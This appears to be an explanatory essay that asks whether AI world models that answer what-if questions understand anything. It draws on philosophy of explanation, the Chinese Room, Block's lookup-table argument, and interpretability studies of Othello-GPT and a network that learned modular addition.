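# Do predictive world models that answer what-if questions show understanding in AI agents?

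## World models, what-if questions and the meaning of understanding

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned representation that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Engineers build world models into robots, game-playing programs and software that operates websites so that these systems can predict the result of an action before taking it. Each prediction answers a what-if question, which asks what would happen, or would have happened, if an action or condition were different. Philosophers disagree about whether a system that answers such questions understands anything. Some hold that understanding is the ability to answer them. Others hold that it lies in the internal structure that produces the answers, and still others argue that a system can simulate well without understanding.

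### A robot at the edge of the ice

Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a frozen pond. It can go straight across or take a longer way round, but the ice is thin, and a robot that falls through cannot get out. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, calculate the average time each route takes in a similar case. They count time in chunks of five movements. The direct path takes 10 chunks if the ice holds, but halfway over the agent falls through with probability 0.5 and stays stuck until the attempt ends at chunk 50. The direct path therefore takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 chunks. The detour takes 20, so the robot should go round.

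An agent can do that calculation without stepping on the ice, but it needs answers to two what-if questions, one for each route, which the world model supplies.

The vocabulary for this comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from rewards. An agent is whatever takes the actions, whether a person, a robot or a program. The state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, here including the robot's position, the thickness of the ice and any cracks under the snow. An agent never sees the state directly, as World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) stresses; it gets observations, such as camera images, which show the snow and not the crack. An action is what the agent does next, and a transition is the change of state that follows. Researchers write the rule for transitions as

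P(s′ | s, a),

the probability that the next state is s′, given that the present state is s and the agent takes action a. For a robot halfway across, with "keep going" as the action, P gives 0.5 to "through the ice" and 0.5 to "still on top". A world model is a learned approximation of this rule. Some return the whole spread of probabilities, others a single predicted state.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, given its situation and goal. The two are easy to keep apart by what goes in and what comes out: a policy takes in a state and gives an action, while a world model takes in a state and an action and gives the next state. A robot can acquire a policy by copying recorded human demonstrations, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, without any explicit model of where its actions lead. (Whether a hidden one forms anyway is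 another dispute.)

Each prediction covers one step. To look further ahead, the program feeds the predicted state back into the world model with the next action, and repeats this for each later action. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Planning by simulation means making rollouts for several action sequences and acting on the best one. In the system that Chowdhury and colleagues start from, a neural network first compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, and the predicted states are also lists of this kind. The planner compares the last list in each rollout with the list for a picture of the goal. The system then carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence, looks at the result, and plans again.

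### From Craik to simulated websites

The usual starting point for the idea is *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), in which the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that thought is useful because it lets us predict events. An engineer can work out on paper whether a bridge will bear a train, without building a series of bridges and driving trains over them. Craik split the process into three steps: translating the outside process into symbols, deriving further symbols by reasoning, and translating those back into outside events. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

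Craik defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies to closely match the rise and fall of the tide. Craik also thought that every such model must break down somewhere because it is a different thing from its original. In his account, a model predicts because its parts relate to one another as the parts of the real process do, whereas the later debate treats prediction and this shared structure separately.

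Early AI researchers wrote world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes how SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks on a table, and reports that such handcrafted models failed to scale up to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined learning a model, planning with it and acting in one loop. Deep neural networks later made it practical to learn much richer models from data.

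Today people often use the term "world model" to mean different things. World Labs, a company that builds three-dimensional world models, applies it to renderers (which output images), simulators (which output states) and even planners (which output actions). Three families matter most for what-if questions.

- **Latent predictors** work on a compressed description of the scene, as the ice-crossing planner does. Another is DreamerV3, an agent that improves its behaviour by "imagining" future scenarios, as Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* puts it.
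- **Video generators** produce the images themselves. OpenAI's Sora makes video clips, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an environment frame by frame in response to a user's commands, according to the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*.
- **Language models** can simulate software. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, had one describe how a web page would change after each candidate click, scored the descriptions, and let the agent make the best-scoring click. They did this partly because real websites are full of actions that an agent cannot take back, such as submitting an order. *DynaWeb* (2026) uses a similar model to produce imagined web pages for an agent to act in. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained language models to predict what comes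 back after an action in seven kinds of environment, among them command-line terminals, Android phones and websites.

Zhu also separates passive predictors, which learn from video how scenes usually continue, from action-conditioned ones, which learn how an environment responds to what an agent does. A passive predictor does not take actions as input, so it cannot compare two routes over a pond. Below, "world model" means an action-conditioned predictor.

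### Three questions about one commute

Some questions about the future of a single car journey require far more of a model than others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy, which *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies to models of road traffic. Suppose a woman drives to work by the main road unless the radio reports bad traffic, in which case she takes the ring road.

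Predicting means estimating what is likely, given how things usually go. For example, if a woman leaves her house at eight on a Monday, her arrival time can be predicted from a record of past Mondays, because that record includes the effects of her habits.

An interventional question is asked before the action, and its answer averages over whatever unknown influences may occur. For example, she might ask how long the trip would take today if she chose the ring road. Her record can mislead her here because she mostly took the ring road on mornings with bad traffic, which makes it look slower than it is. She needs the average trip time over all the traffic she might meet today, with the route set by her choice and not by the radio.

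An individual counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a past event if someone had acted differently under the same unknown influences. For example, a driver took the main road, where a lorry had broken down, and arrived forty minutes late. The counterfactual question is whether she would have been on time that morning if she had taken the ring road, given the same breakdown and the traffic it diverted. Nobody observed the answer, because she drove only one of the two routes.

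The robot at the pond needs interventional answers to choose its route. If it falls in, its designers will want the individual counterfactual, to tell whether the cause was a bad decision or bad luck. But *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that records of what happened, however many there are, are not enough to settle individual counterfactuals.

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the agent can do afterwards. A mistake is recoverable if later actions can undo its effects at an acceptable cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that puts an item in the cart and then takes it out. An outcome is irreversible if later actions can't undo it at an acceptable cost, or at all, as with the fall through the ice.

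### What "understands" could mean

We still need to say what it would take for the robot to understand ice. *Machine understanding* (2026), by Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm, Olga Russakovsky and Tania Lombrozo, is the most useful review of the options, and draws on cognitive science, philosophy and computer science. They do not defend their own account, but they treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to specify both. Suppose a web agent consults a separate language model that simulates pages. The system could be the agent alone or the agent together with its simulator, and one might understand online shopping while the other does not. The target must be specified just as carefully, since understanding this pond takes less than understanding ice in general.

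On an ability account, understanding consists of what a system can do. One source of this view is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, so someone who uses "bottle" properly in all sorts of contexts thereby understands it. Its supporters disagree about which abilities count. Candidates include making predictions, solving problems and, for the philosopher James Woodward, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

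On a structure account, understanding consists in what a system represents internally. Chen and colleagues call such accounts "model based", but engineers also use that phrase for planning with a world model, so "structure account" is less ambiguous. Researchers guided by this view try to read a network's internal activity to see whether it mirrors the thing the network is meant to understand.

Both accounts have a weakness. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person keeps misapplying it, and few people would call that understanding, so having the right internal structure seems not to be enough. Ability accounts must explain what general ability a good score shows, since any test has finitely many questions. Some philosophers therefore combine the two. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires an adequate internal model that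 tracks real regularities, a stable connection between that model and its target, and reliable prediction.

Two further requirements could be added to either account. The first concerns causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions, and a second Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that the system understands the first Alex but not the second is relying on history, because nothing else differs. A strict version of this requirement might count against a robot that had only experienced ice in a simulator. The second requirement is subjective experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, she means that the girl has not experienced it, even if she can define the word. This requirement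 seems somewhat plausible for understanding another person's grief, but much less so for understanding ice.

The distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it applies to all of these accounts. A high score on a law exam is usually treated as evidence, because people who score well tend to have the knowledge and general skill that the exam samples. That link may not hold for a machine. On a structure account, a test score can only ever be evidence, however good the test. On an ability account, the performance itself can be the understanding, and findings from inside the network become indirect evidence that the ability will carry over to cases nobody has tried.

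### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two imaginary systems that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed times and distances, and on one test it gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds, that gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so real objects often fall a little less far than it predicts, and EQUATION is right for only 76% of the inputs on the same test.

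Two scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark thinks performing well on the test is at least part of understanding, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because it represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table only lists cases. More test questions of the same sort would not bring them closer to agreement, because they already agree on every fact and disagree about what the score measures.

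Someone who holds an ability account need not agree with Dr Benchmark, though. If both systems are asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing useful if it has no entry for that time. If success on new cases counts as part of the ability, EQUATION does better on performance alone. This is the better form of the ability account, and it fits how AI researchers test systems on problems unlike those in training. But the result depends on which new cases are tested. EQUATION does better with dense balls at unlisted times, while LOOK-UP does better at listed times when there is plenty of air resistance. Whoever picks the test has to decide which variations matter, and that decision already depends on a view of how falling works. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts converge in practice for this reason.

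The further requirements make less difference than one might expect. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal link to falling objects, including the effects of air. It might then understand something narrow, such as how these objects fall in this place, but hardly gravity. The requirement of experience does not readily settle whether either system understands.

The formula and the table differ most clearly when conditions change. Replacing 9.8 with the Moon's value, about 1.6, makes the formula give a fall of 3.2 metres in two seconds, which is very nearly right because the Moon has almost no air. The table would need new measurements made on the Moon. World models can differ in the same way. A model that had only memorised which state followed which action would still predict next states and answer any what-if question that its memory covered. A robot with a record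 of a thousand crossings of one frozen pond might well choose better there than a robot that calculates what ice will bear from its thickness and the load. But if both robots had to carry twice the weight, the first would have no record of crossings with that load, while the second would need to change only one number in its calculation.

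## The view that answering what-if questions is understanding

The ability account is strongest when its defenders specify which ability they mean. James Woodward supplied one while working on the nature of explanation. Woodward (1997) held that a good explanation shows both why we should have expected an outcome and how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different, so it answers a range of what-if questions. Other philosophers then extended the idea from explanations to people, suggesting that perhaps a person who understands is one who can answer such questions.

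### From explanation to understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates Woodward's account with a long, straight, evenly charged wire. To explain the strength of the electric field around it, a physicist needs a general rule (Coulomb's law of electric force) and the actual conditions (the wire's shape and the charge on each metre of it). Together these give the right field, and they explain it because the same rule also gives the right field under other conditions, for instance if someone bends the wire into a loop or flattens it into a plane. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Likewise, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have got pregnant without them.

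An explanation can sit in a book that nobody has read, so a criterion of understanding also has to cover what people can do with an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several proposals for what this ability is. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen, and can anticipate whether and how changing one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm compares what such people have in mind to a "mobile" map of what depends on what. When one part of the map changes, they can trace the effects on the rest.

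Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is so requires "cognitive control" over the connection between a conclusion and the reason for it, which means being able to draw a variety of inferences from that connection. Suppose a friend tells you that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. You might believe this on your friend's word and still have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why, you should also be able to work out, for example, whether the reason still applies if the money never reaches anyone in need. Because Hills regards understanding as a skill, she also thinks it is hard to pass on just by telling someone. On her view, a language model that repeats a textbook's reason has not yet shown that it understands why.

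Henk de Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, also treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory doesn't have to be true, but it does have to be intelligible to the scientists who use it, so they can gain understanding from an idealised model. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, test intelligibility by whether scientists can see a theory's consequences in outline without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Which theories pass depends on the scientists' context and can change over time. For a world model, this test is harder to pass than a test of prediction alone. A model that needs a thousand-step rollout to find that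 a longer pendulum swings more slowly predicts correctly but hardly meets the test.

All these proposals have the advantage of not relying on how understanding feels. De Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often wrongly think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift. A few what-if questions about the rotor would show that they don't.

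Some philosophers doubt that the abilities involved in understanding are special. Emily Sullivan points out that you know a traffic light is red only if you would also have got the colour right in similar situations, so even plain knowledge involves an ability to track changes. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". This objection challenges the idea that understanding needs a distinctive psychology, but it doesn't challenge the what-if criterion, and if anything it makes understanding in machines more plausible.

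### Changing a pendulum

The criterion still needs to specify what range of questions an agent must answer, and how accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, provide most of this, although they were comparing explanatory rules, not minds or machines. For them, a rule explains an outcome only if it stays correct under some changes that make the outcome different. It should also hold throughout some range of conditions around the actual ones. They compare a rule that is right only at scattered points to a broken watch, which tells the right time twice a day. Beyond that minimum, a rule is better if it is more accurate, holds over a wider range, or includes more of the things the outcome depends on. Some of the cases should also be new, as in the example of the mechanic.

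These conditions fit together as follows. Let x stand for the conditions, x₀ for the actual ones, y(x) for the true outcome and a(x) for the system's answer. The system understands why the outcome is y(x₀), over a range R and to within a tolerance ε, if

|a(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε for every x in R.

R must include everything close to x₀ and some conditions the system has never encountered. It must also include some conditions that shift the outcome by more than 2ε, because otherwise a system could pass by giving the same answer every time.

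A pendulum makes a good test case. For small swings, the time it takes to swing there and back is

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a one-metre string on Earth, T is about 2.0 seconds. A four-metre string makes it 4.0 seconds, and moving the original pendulum to the Moon makes it about 4.9. Doubling the mass of the bob makes no difference. A system that always answers "no change" would therefore be right about mass and wrong about the other two.

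A world model predicts the pendulum's next angle and speed rather than its period T, so a researcher would have to change one condition, run a rollout and time the swing in the predicted states. That works only if the model takes length, mass and gravity as inputs, or can infer them from what it observes. In the equation of motion, the angular acceleration is −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. Length and gravity appear only as the ratio g/L, which is always 9.8 for a one-metre pendulum on Earth. A model trained on that pendulum alone could learn the number 9.8 and predict every later swing perfectly, but it could not predict the effect of a longer string or weaker gravity.

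Training on more pendulums helps only if they vary in the right ways. If a school hangs its heaviest bobs on its longest strings, the heavier bobs in its records will swing more slowly, and a model could learn to associate weight with slow swings. Woodward's questions are about interventions, which are changes that can affect the outcome only through the thing the experimenter changes. In this case, the intervention is hanging a heavier bob on the same length of string, and the right answer is that each swing takes the same time as before.

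To pass, a world model might have to predict the time of a pendulum's swing to within a twentieth of a second for any string between half a metre and two metres, under any gravity between the Moon's and the Earth's, with bobs of various weights and in combinations missing from its training. Widening the range of conditions makes the test harder. The standard pendulum formula is less than 1% out if the pendulum starts within 20 degrees of the vertical, but a pendulum that starts from the horizontal takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts. A world model trained on both large and small swings could predict the large ones more accurately than the formula.

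### Understanding a little, or only about some things

Understanding comes in degrees because a system can meet this criterion over a wider or narrower range. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a threshold with a continuum above it. A rule that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives is just above the threshold. It works for modest changes but fails if a gardener pours on most of the season's water on the last day. Galileo's law of falling bodies holds over a wider range, but it fails for a fall from a very great height or on Mars. Newton's laws cover those cases too, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, while Galileo's law holds them constant. Similarly, a system that can handle changes in a pendulum's length, mass and gravity understands the pendulum better than one that can handle only changes in length.

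However, understanding can't be ranked on a single scale. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that old-fashioned institutional economics often described its subject accurately but explained little, while the modern theory of industrial organisation explains more but fits individual firms less well. Two world models of a pendulum could differ in the same way. One might time swings to a hundredth of a second but only handle changes in length, while the other is roughly right about everything. Which of them understands pendulums better may depend on what the understanding is for.

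The criterion also makes understanding relative to a domain. Hooke's law, which relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched, holds only until the spring breaks, and even Newton's law of gravitation fails where the effects of general relativity become important (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). So a world model can understand pendulums without understanding ice. It might even understand pendulums in a laboratory but fail to recognise that a child on a swing is roughly a pendulum. Strevens (2024) would count that as a gap in understanding, because he thinks grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it.

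A drawback of this view is that a system needs to do very little to have some understanding. On this view, a one-line program that computes a pendulum's period T from its length L and gravitational acceleration g understands pendulums to some extent, and perhaps better than many people do. Defenders can accept that as long as they specify the domain the program understands.

### A man with a rulebook

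The best-known objection to accounts of this kind is that a system could give all the right answers and understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some symbols with others. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he gives such good replies that people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions Searle drew. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. The broader one is that minds are not computer-like systems and must result from biological processes.

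One reply to Searle was to put the computer inside a robot that can see and move, which brings the case close to an agent with a world model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answers that the man inside still understands only the rules, even though some of the symbols now come from a television camera and others drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He could do the work of a world model in the same way, taking in symbols for a state and an action and returning symbols for the next state, without knowing that they describe a pendulum.

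An ability theorist can agree that the man does not understand pendulums, because he can't answer when asked in English what the pendulum would do on a longer string. Only the man and the rulebook together can answer, and only in Chinese, so any understanding would belong to the whole system. That sounds odd, but Searle's story gives little other reason to reject it. The reply is harder to accept if the man memorizes all the responses, since then there is no larger system to credit. He still can't answer in English, but an ability theorist has to say that he understands whatever his Chinese answers cover.

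### A table with every answer

Searle's rules could be compact and still answer questions nobody had written down in advance. A table of stored answers seems easier to dismiss. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, could not give the distance for a time it did not list, and Hitchcock and Woodward's watch example also seems to count against it.

But a table can cover the gaps between its entries if they are close enough together. A pendulum's period rises from 1.42 to 2.84 seconds as its string lengthens from half a metre to two metres. A table of 71 well-spaced lengths in that range, read at the nearest entry, gives the period to within a hundredth of a second, even for lengths it does not list. By the criterion above, the table understands how the period depends on length. Tables become impractical only as variables are added. With 71 values each for length, gravity, mass and starting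 angle, the table needs over 25 million entries, most of them redundant because mass does not affect the period.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an extreme case of this. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. A machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the way the present one has, and types the next line. It could pass for a person through an hour of a judge's questions, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but Chen and colleagues also apply the example to understanding. Block extended it to a robot, assuming that the robot's senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time. A world model built the same way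 would store the next state for every state and action, and would answer any what-if question by looking up the answer.

Block argued that new questions would not always expose a finite table, because for a test of any fixed length, a large enough table covers every question that could be asked. Removing the time limit does not solve this, because people would also fail a long enough test, such as one that lasted five hundred years.

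A second reply is that no such table could exist. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such an account.

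If you share his verdict on the machine, that answer counts against the ability account as a definition, but much less against what-if questions as evidence about real systems. No real system can store the table, so one that correctly answers enough varied questions must be using a more compact method. Millière and Buckner (2026) make a similar point about language models in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. These models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in it. Millière and Buckner add that a more careful sceptic can still say that the models do well close to their training examples and unreliably far from them. The 71-entry pendulum table has the same limitation, since it gives a usable answer for a length of 1.03 metres but not for ten metres.

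Block's verdict is harder to assess. He compares his machine to a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's play only echoes theirs, and Block thinks the machine likewise echoes its programmers. This argument fits conversation better than physics, because a pendulum table filled in by instruments would not echo anyone's intelligence. Block also says the machine's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence needs, but admits he can't say much about what richness is.

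An ability theorist could rule out the table by requiring the system to produce its answers without an explosive growth in stored cases or search. Block replied that this gives up the original position, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He still thought that Martians who behaved as we do but had quite different internal mechanisms would be intelligent. Adding the condition keeps most of the ability account and may well produce the best version of it. But then two systems could give the same answer to every what-if question and still differ in what they understand, and nobody could tell which was which without looking inside.

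## The view that understanding lies in internal structure

On a structure account, a right answer counts only if it comes from something inside the system that mirrors how the world works.

One reason to examine internal structure is that systems often get right answers for the wrong reasons. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like the ones it had trained on, but it tended to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. An ability theorist can reply that a test with rulers beside benign lesions would have exposed this. That's true, but someone would have to suspect rulers before designing that test. Looking inside the network might show what it relies on before anyone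 has guessed how it will fail.

### A ball on a box

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly every time, but when they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. The new words would not confuse someone who pictures the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, based on its training text, which works less well for rarer phrases. They call the ability to give good answers "instrumental knowledge", and reserve "worldly knowledge" for answers that draw on a model of the things themselves. GPT-4 is now an old system, but the example still illustrates this distinction.

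For Yildirim and Paul, a world model is a causal abstraction of real things and processes that preserves their structure. Another version of their definition, which Mitchell quotes, describes "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" that are also efficient to compute with. Chen and colleagues use similar wording. The definition has two main conditions:

- **Structure-preserving** means that relations among the internal states match relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a street map match distances on the ground. This is close to what Craik called "relation-structure".
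- **Behaviorally efficacious** means that the system's success depends on this match. Millière and Buckner explain why the first condition is too weak alone: structural matches are everywhere, and anyone who looks for one can find it.

This use of "world model" differs from the one in reinforcement learning. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that researchers who study the insides of networks use the term for a representation from which one could reconstruct the present state, whether or not it predicts the next state. "Internal model" is a clearer name for such a representation.

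Yildirim and Paul suggest why a network trained only to predict text might acquire an internal model. They argue that it has too few weights to store all its training text, so it has to compress the text, and one way to compress data is to recover the process that produced it. But there are many other ways, and they admit that believing language models do this takes "a leap of faith", so experiments are needed to find out whether the models do.

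### Reading a state and changing it

Millière and Buckner explain the method with a grammatical example, in which researchers want to know whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural when it chooses a verb.

1. They run many sentences through the model, each labelled singular or plural, and record the activations (the numbers that one layer of the network produces).
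2. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from those numbers. The simplest kind is linear. It calculates w·x + b, where x is the list of activations and w and b are learned, and reads a positive result as "plural" and a negative one as "singular".
3. They try the probe on new sentences.
4. They alter the activations until the probe reads "singular" where it used to read "plural", leaving the rest as undisturbed as they can.
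5. They let the model finish, and check whether "are" has become "is".

The first three steps show that the model contains the information, and the last two test whether the model uses it. The method can also reveal mistakes, which matters because a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural". If it does, and changing the internal state so that the probe reads "singular" corrects the verb, there is good reason to think the model had misrepresented the subject.

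### A network that plays Othello

The best-known use of this method concerns the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

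Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with legal moves. The model was given no board or rules. Each playable square was one of 60 words, with no indication that, for example, C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

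The researchers checked whether the network had simply memorised games by retraining it without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, while nonlinear probes got the error rate down to 1.7% at the best layer. A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried one on an untrained network, where it was wrong about 26% of the time. The trained network must therefore have done most of this computation.

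The researchers then adjusted the network's activations for each of 1,000 positions until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed, down from 2.68 without the intervention. The average after intervention was 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from games that reached them.

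Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the same disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. The researchers could change a disc's recorded owner just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, and this was about as effective as the earlier method.

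These experiments give strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation. There is less evidence that the representation is laid out like the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, plotted the directions that the linear probes had found for all 64 squares and got a recognisable grid, with neighbouring squares next to each other. But they did not test whether the network uses this grid, and Li and colleagues had seen a fainter grid even without a trained network.

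The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), took Othello-GPT as a compelling demonstration that language models build world models and so, "to some extent", understand the world. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one board game. Yildirim and Paul note that the network needed more than a million examples to learn a tiny world in which every square had its own word. Ordinary text does not match words to things so neatly. They also cite a study that found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how language models arrange colour words and how people perceive colours.

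### One board or many small rules

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the games, from about move 30 onwards, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This is odd if the network works out the legal moves from the board, because it should then have the board right first. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler shortcut may be enough.

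Later work found many such shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that found rules that update particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. It also found neurons that act as a clock, favouring edge squares late in the game because moves there are more common by then. Millière and Buckner conclude that Othello-GPT represents the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer, rather than with a single, consistent method. Tests of a network trained on taxi routes, described later, raise a similar doubt.

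Others have found more support for a shared board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard argue that language models trained on Othello learn the game's structure and rules rather than just memorising patterns. Beckmann and Queloz report that Yuan and Søgaard found strikingly similar internal boards in newer and larger models with different designs. *MetaOthello* makes the problem harder by varying the rules, so that the same list of moves leads to different boards under different rules. To get the board right, a network must also take account of which version of the game is being played.

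The two sides are partly answering different questions. Probes show what information the network holds about the board, and the work on heuristics shows how the network computes it. Many narrow rules can together produce an accurate record of a board. So if understanding a position requires only an accurate record that guides play, Othello-GPT mostly qualifies. It probably doesn't qualify if understanding requires a grasp of the one rule behind all the flips, and one would expect it to make mistakes in positions that its local rules don't cover. Freeborn thinks this is typical of neural networks. His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" holds that they often understand something real, but in pieces that work locally and aren't unified into a few general principles.

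Researchers can also use Othello-GPT to answer some what-if questions about the board, by adding a different move to the list and reading the resulting position with a probe. But Millière and Buckner find no evidence that the network itself compares future positions in this way before it moves. It may be only a sophisticated policy that includes a representation of the board.

### Concepts, facts and principles

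Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to build a more general account of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers of it, each with its own kind of mechanism.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways one thing can appear. It works through a "feature", a direction in activation space that represents the thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for mentions of the bridge in various languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

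**State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts. In a simplified case, a strong weight links the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the feature for being in San Francisco, so activating the first activates the second. Links like this are fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz give Othello-GPT as an example of a network that can also track facts as they change.

**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. The main example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 rather than 126. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

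When researchers took the network apart, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turns a and b into angles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores exactly 1. With k = 1, its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. A larger k separates neighbours better but creates false peaks elsewhere. With k = 2, for example, 69 also scores 0.998, although with k = 1 it scores almost −1. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

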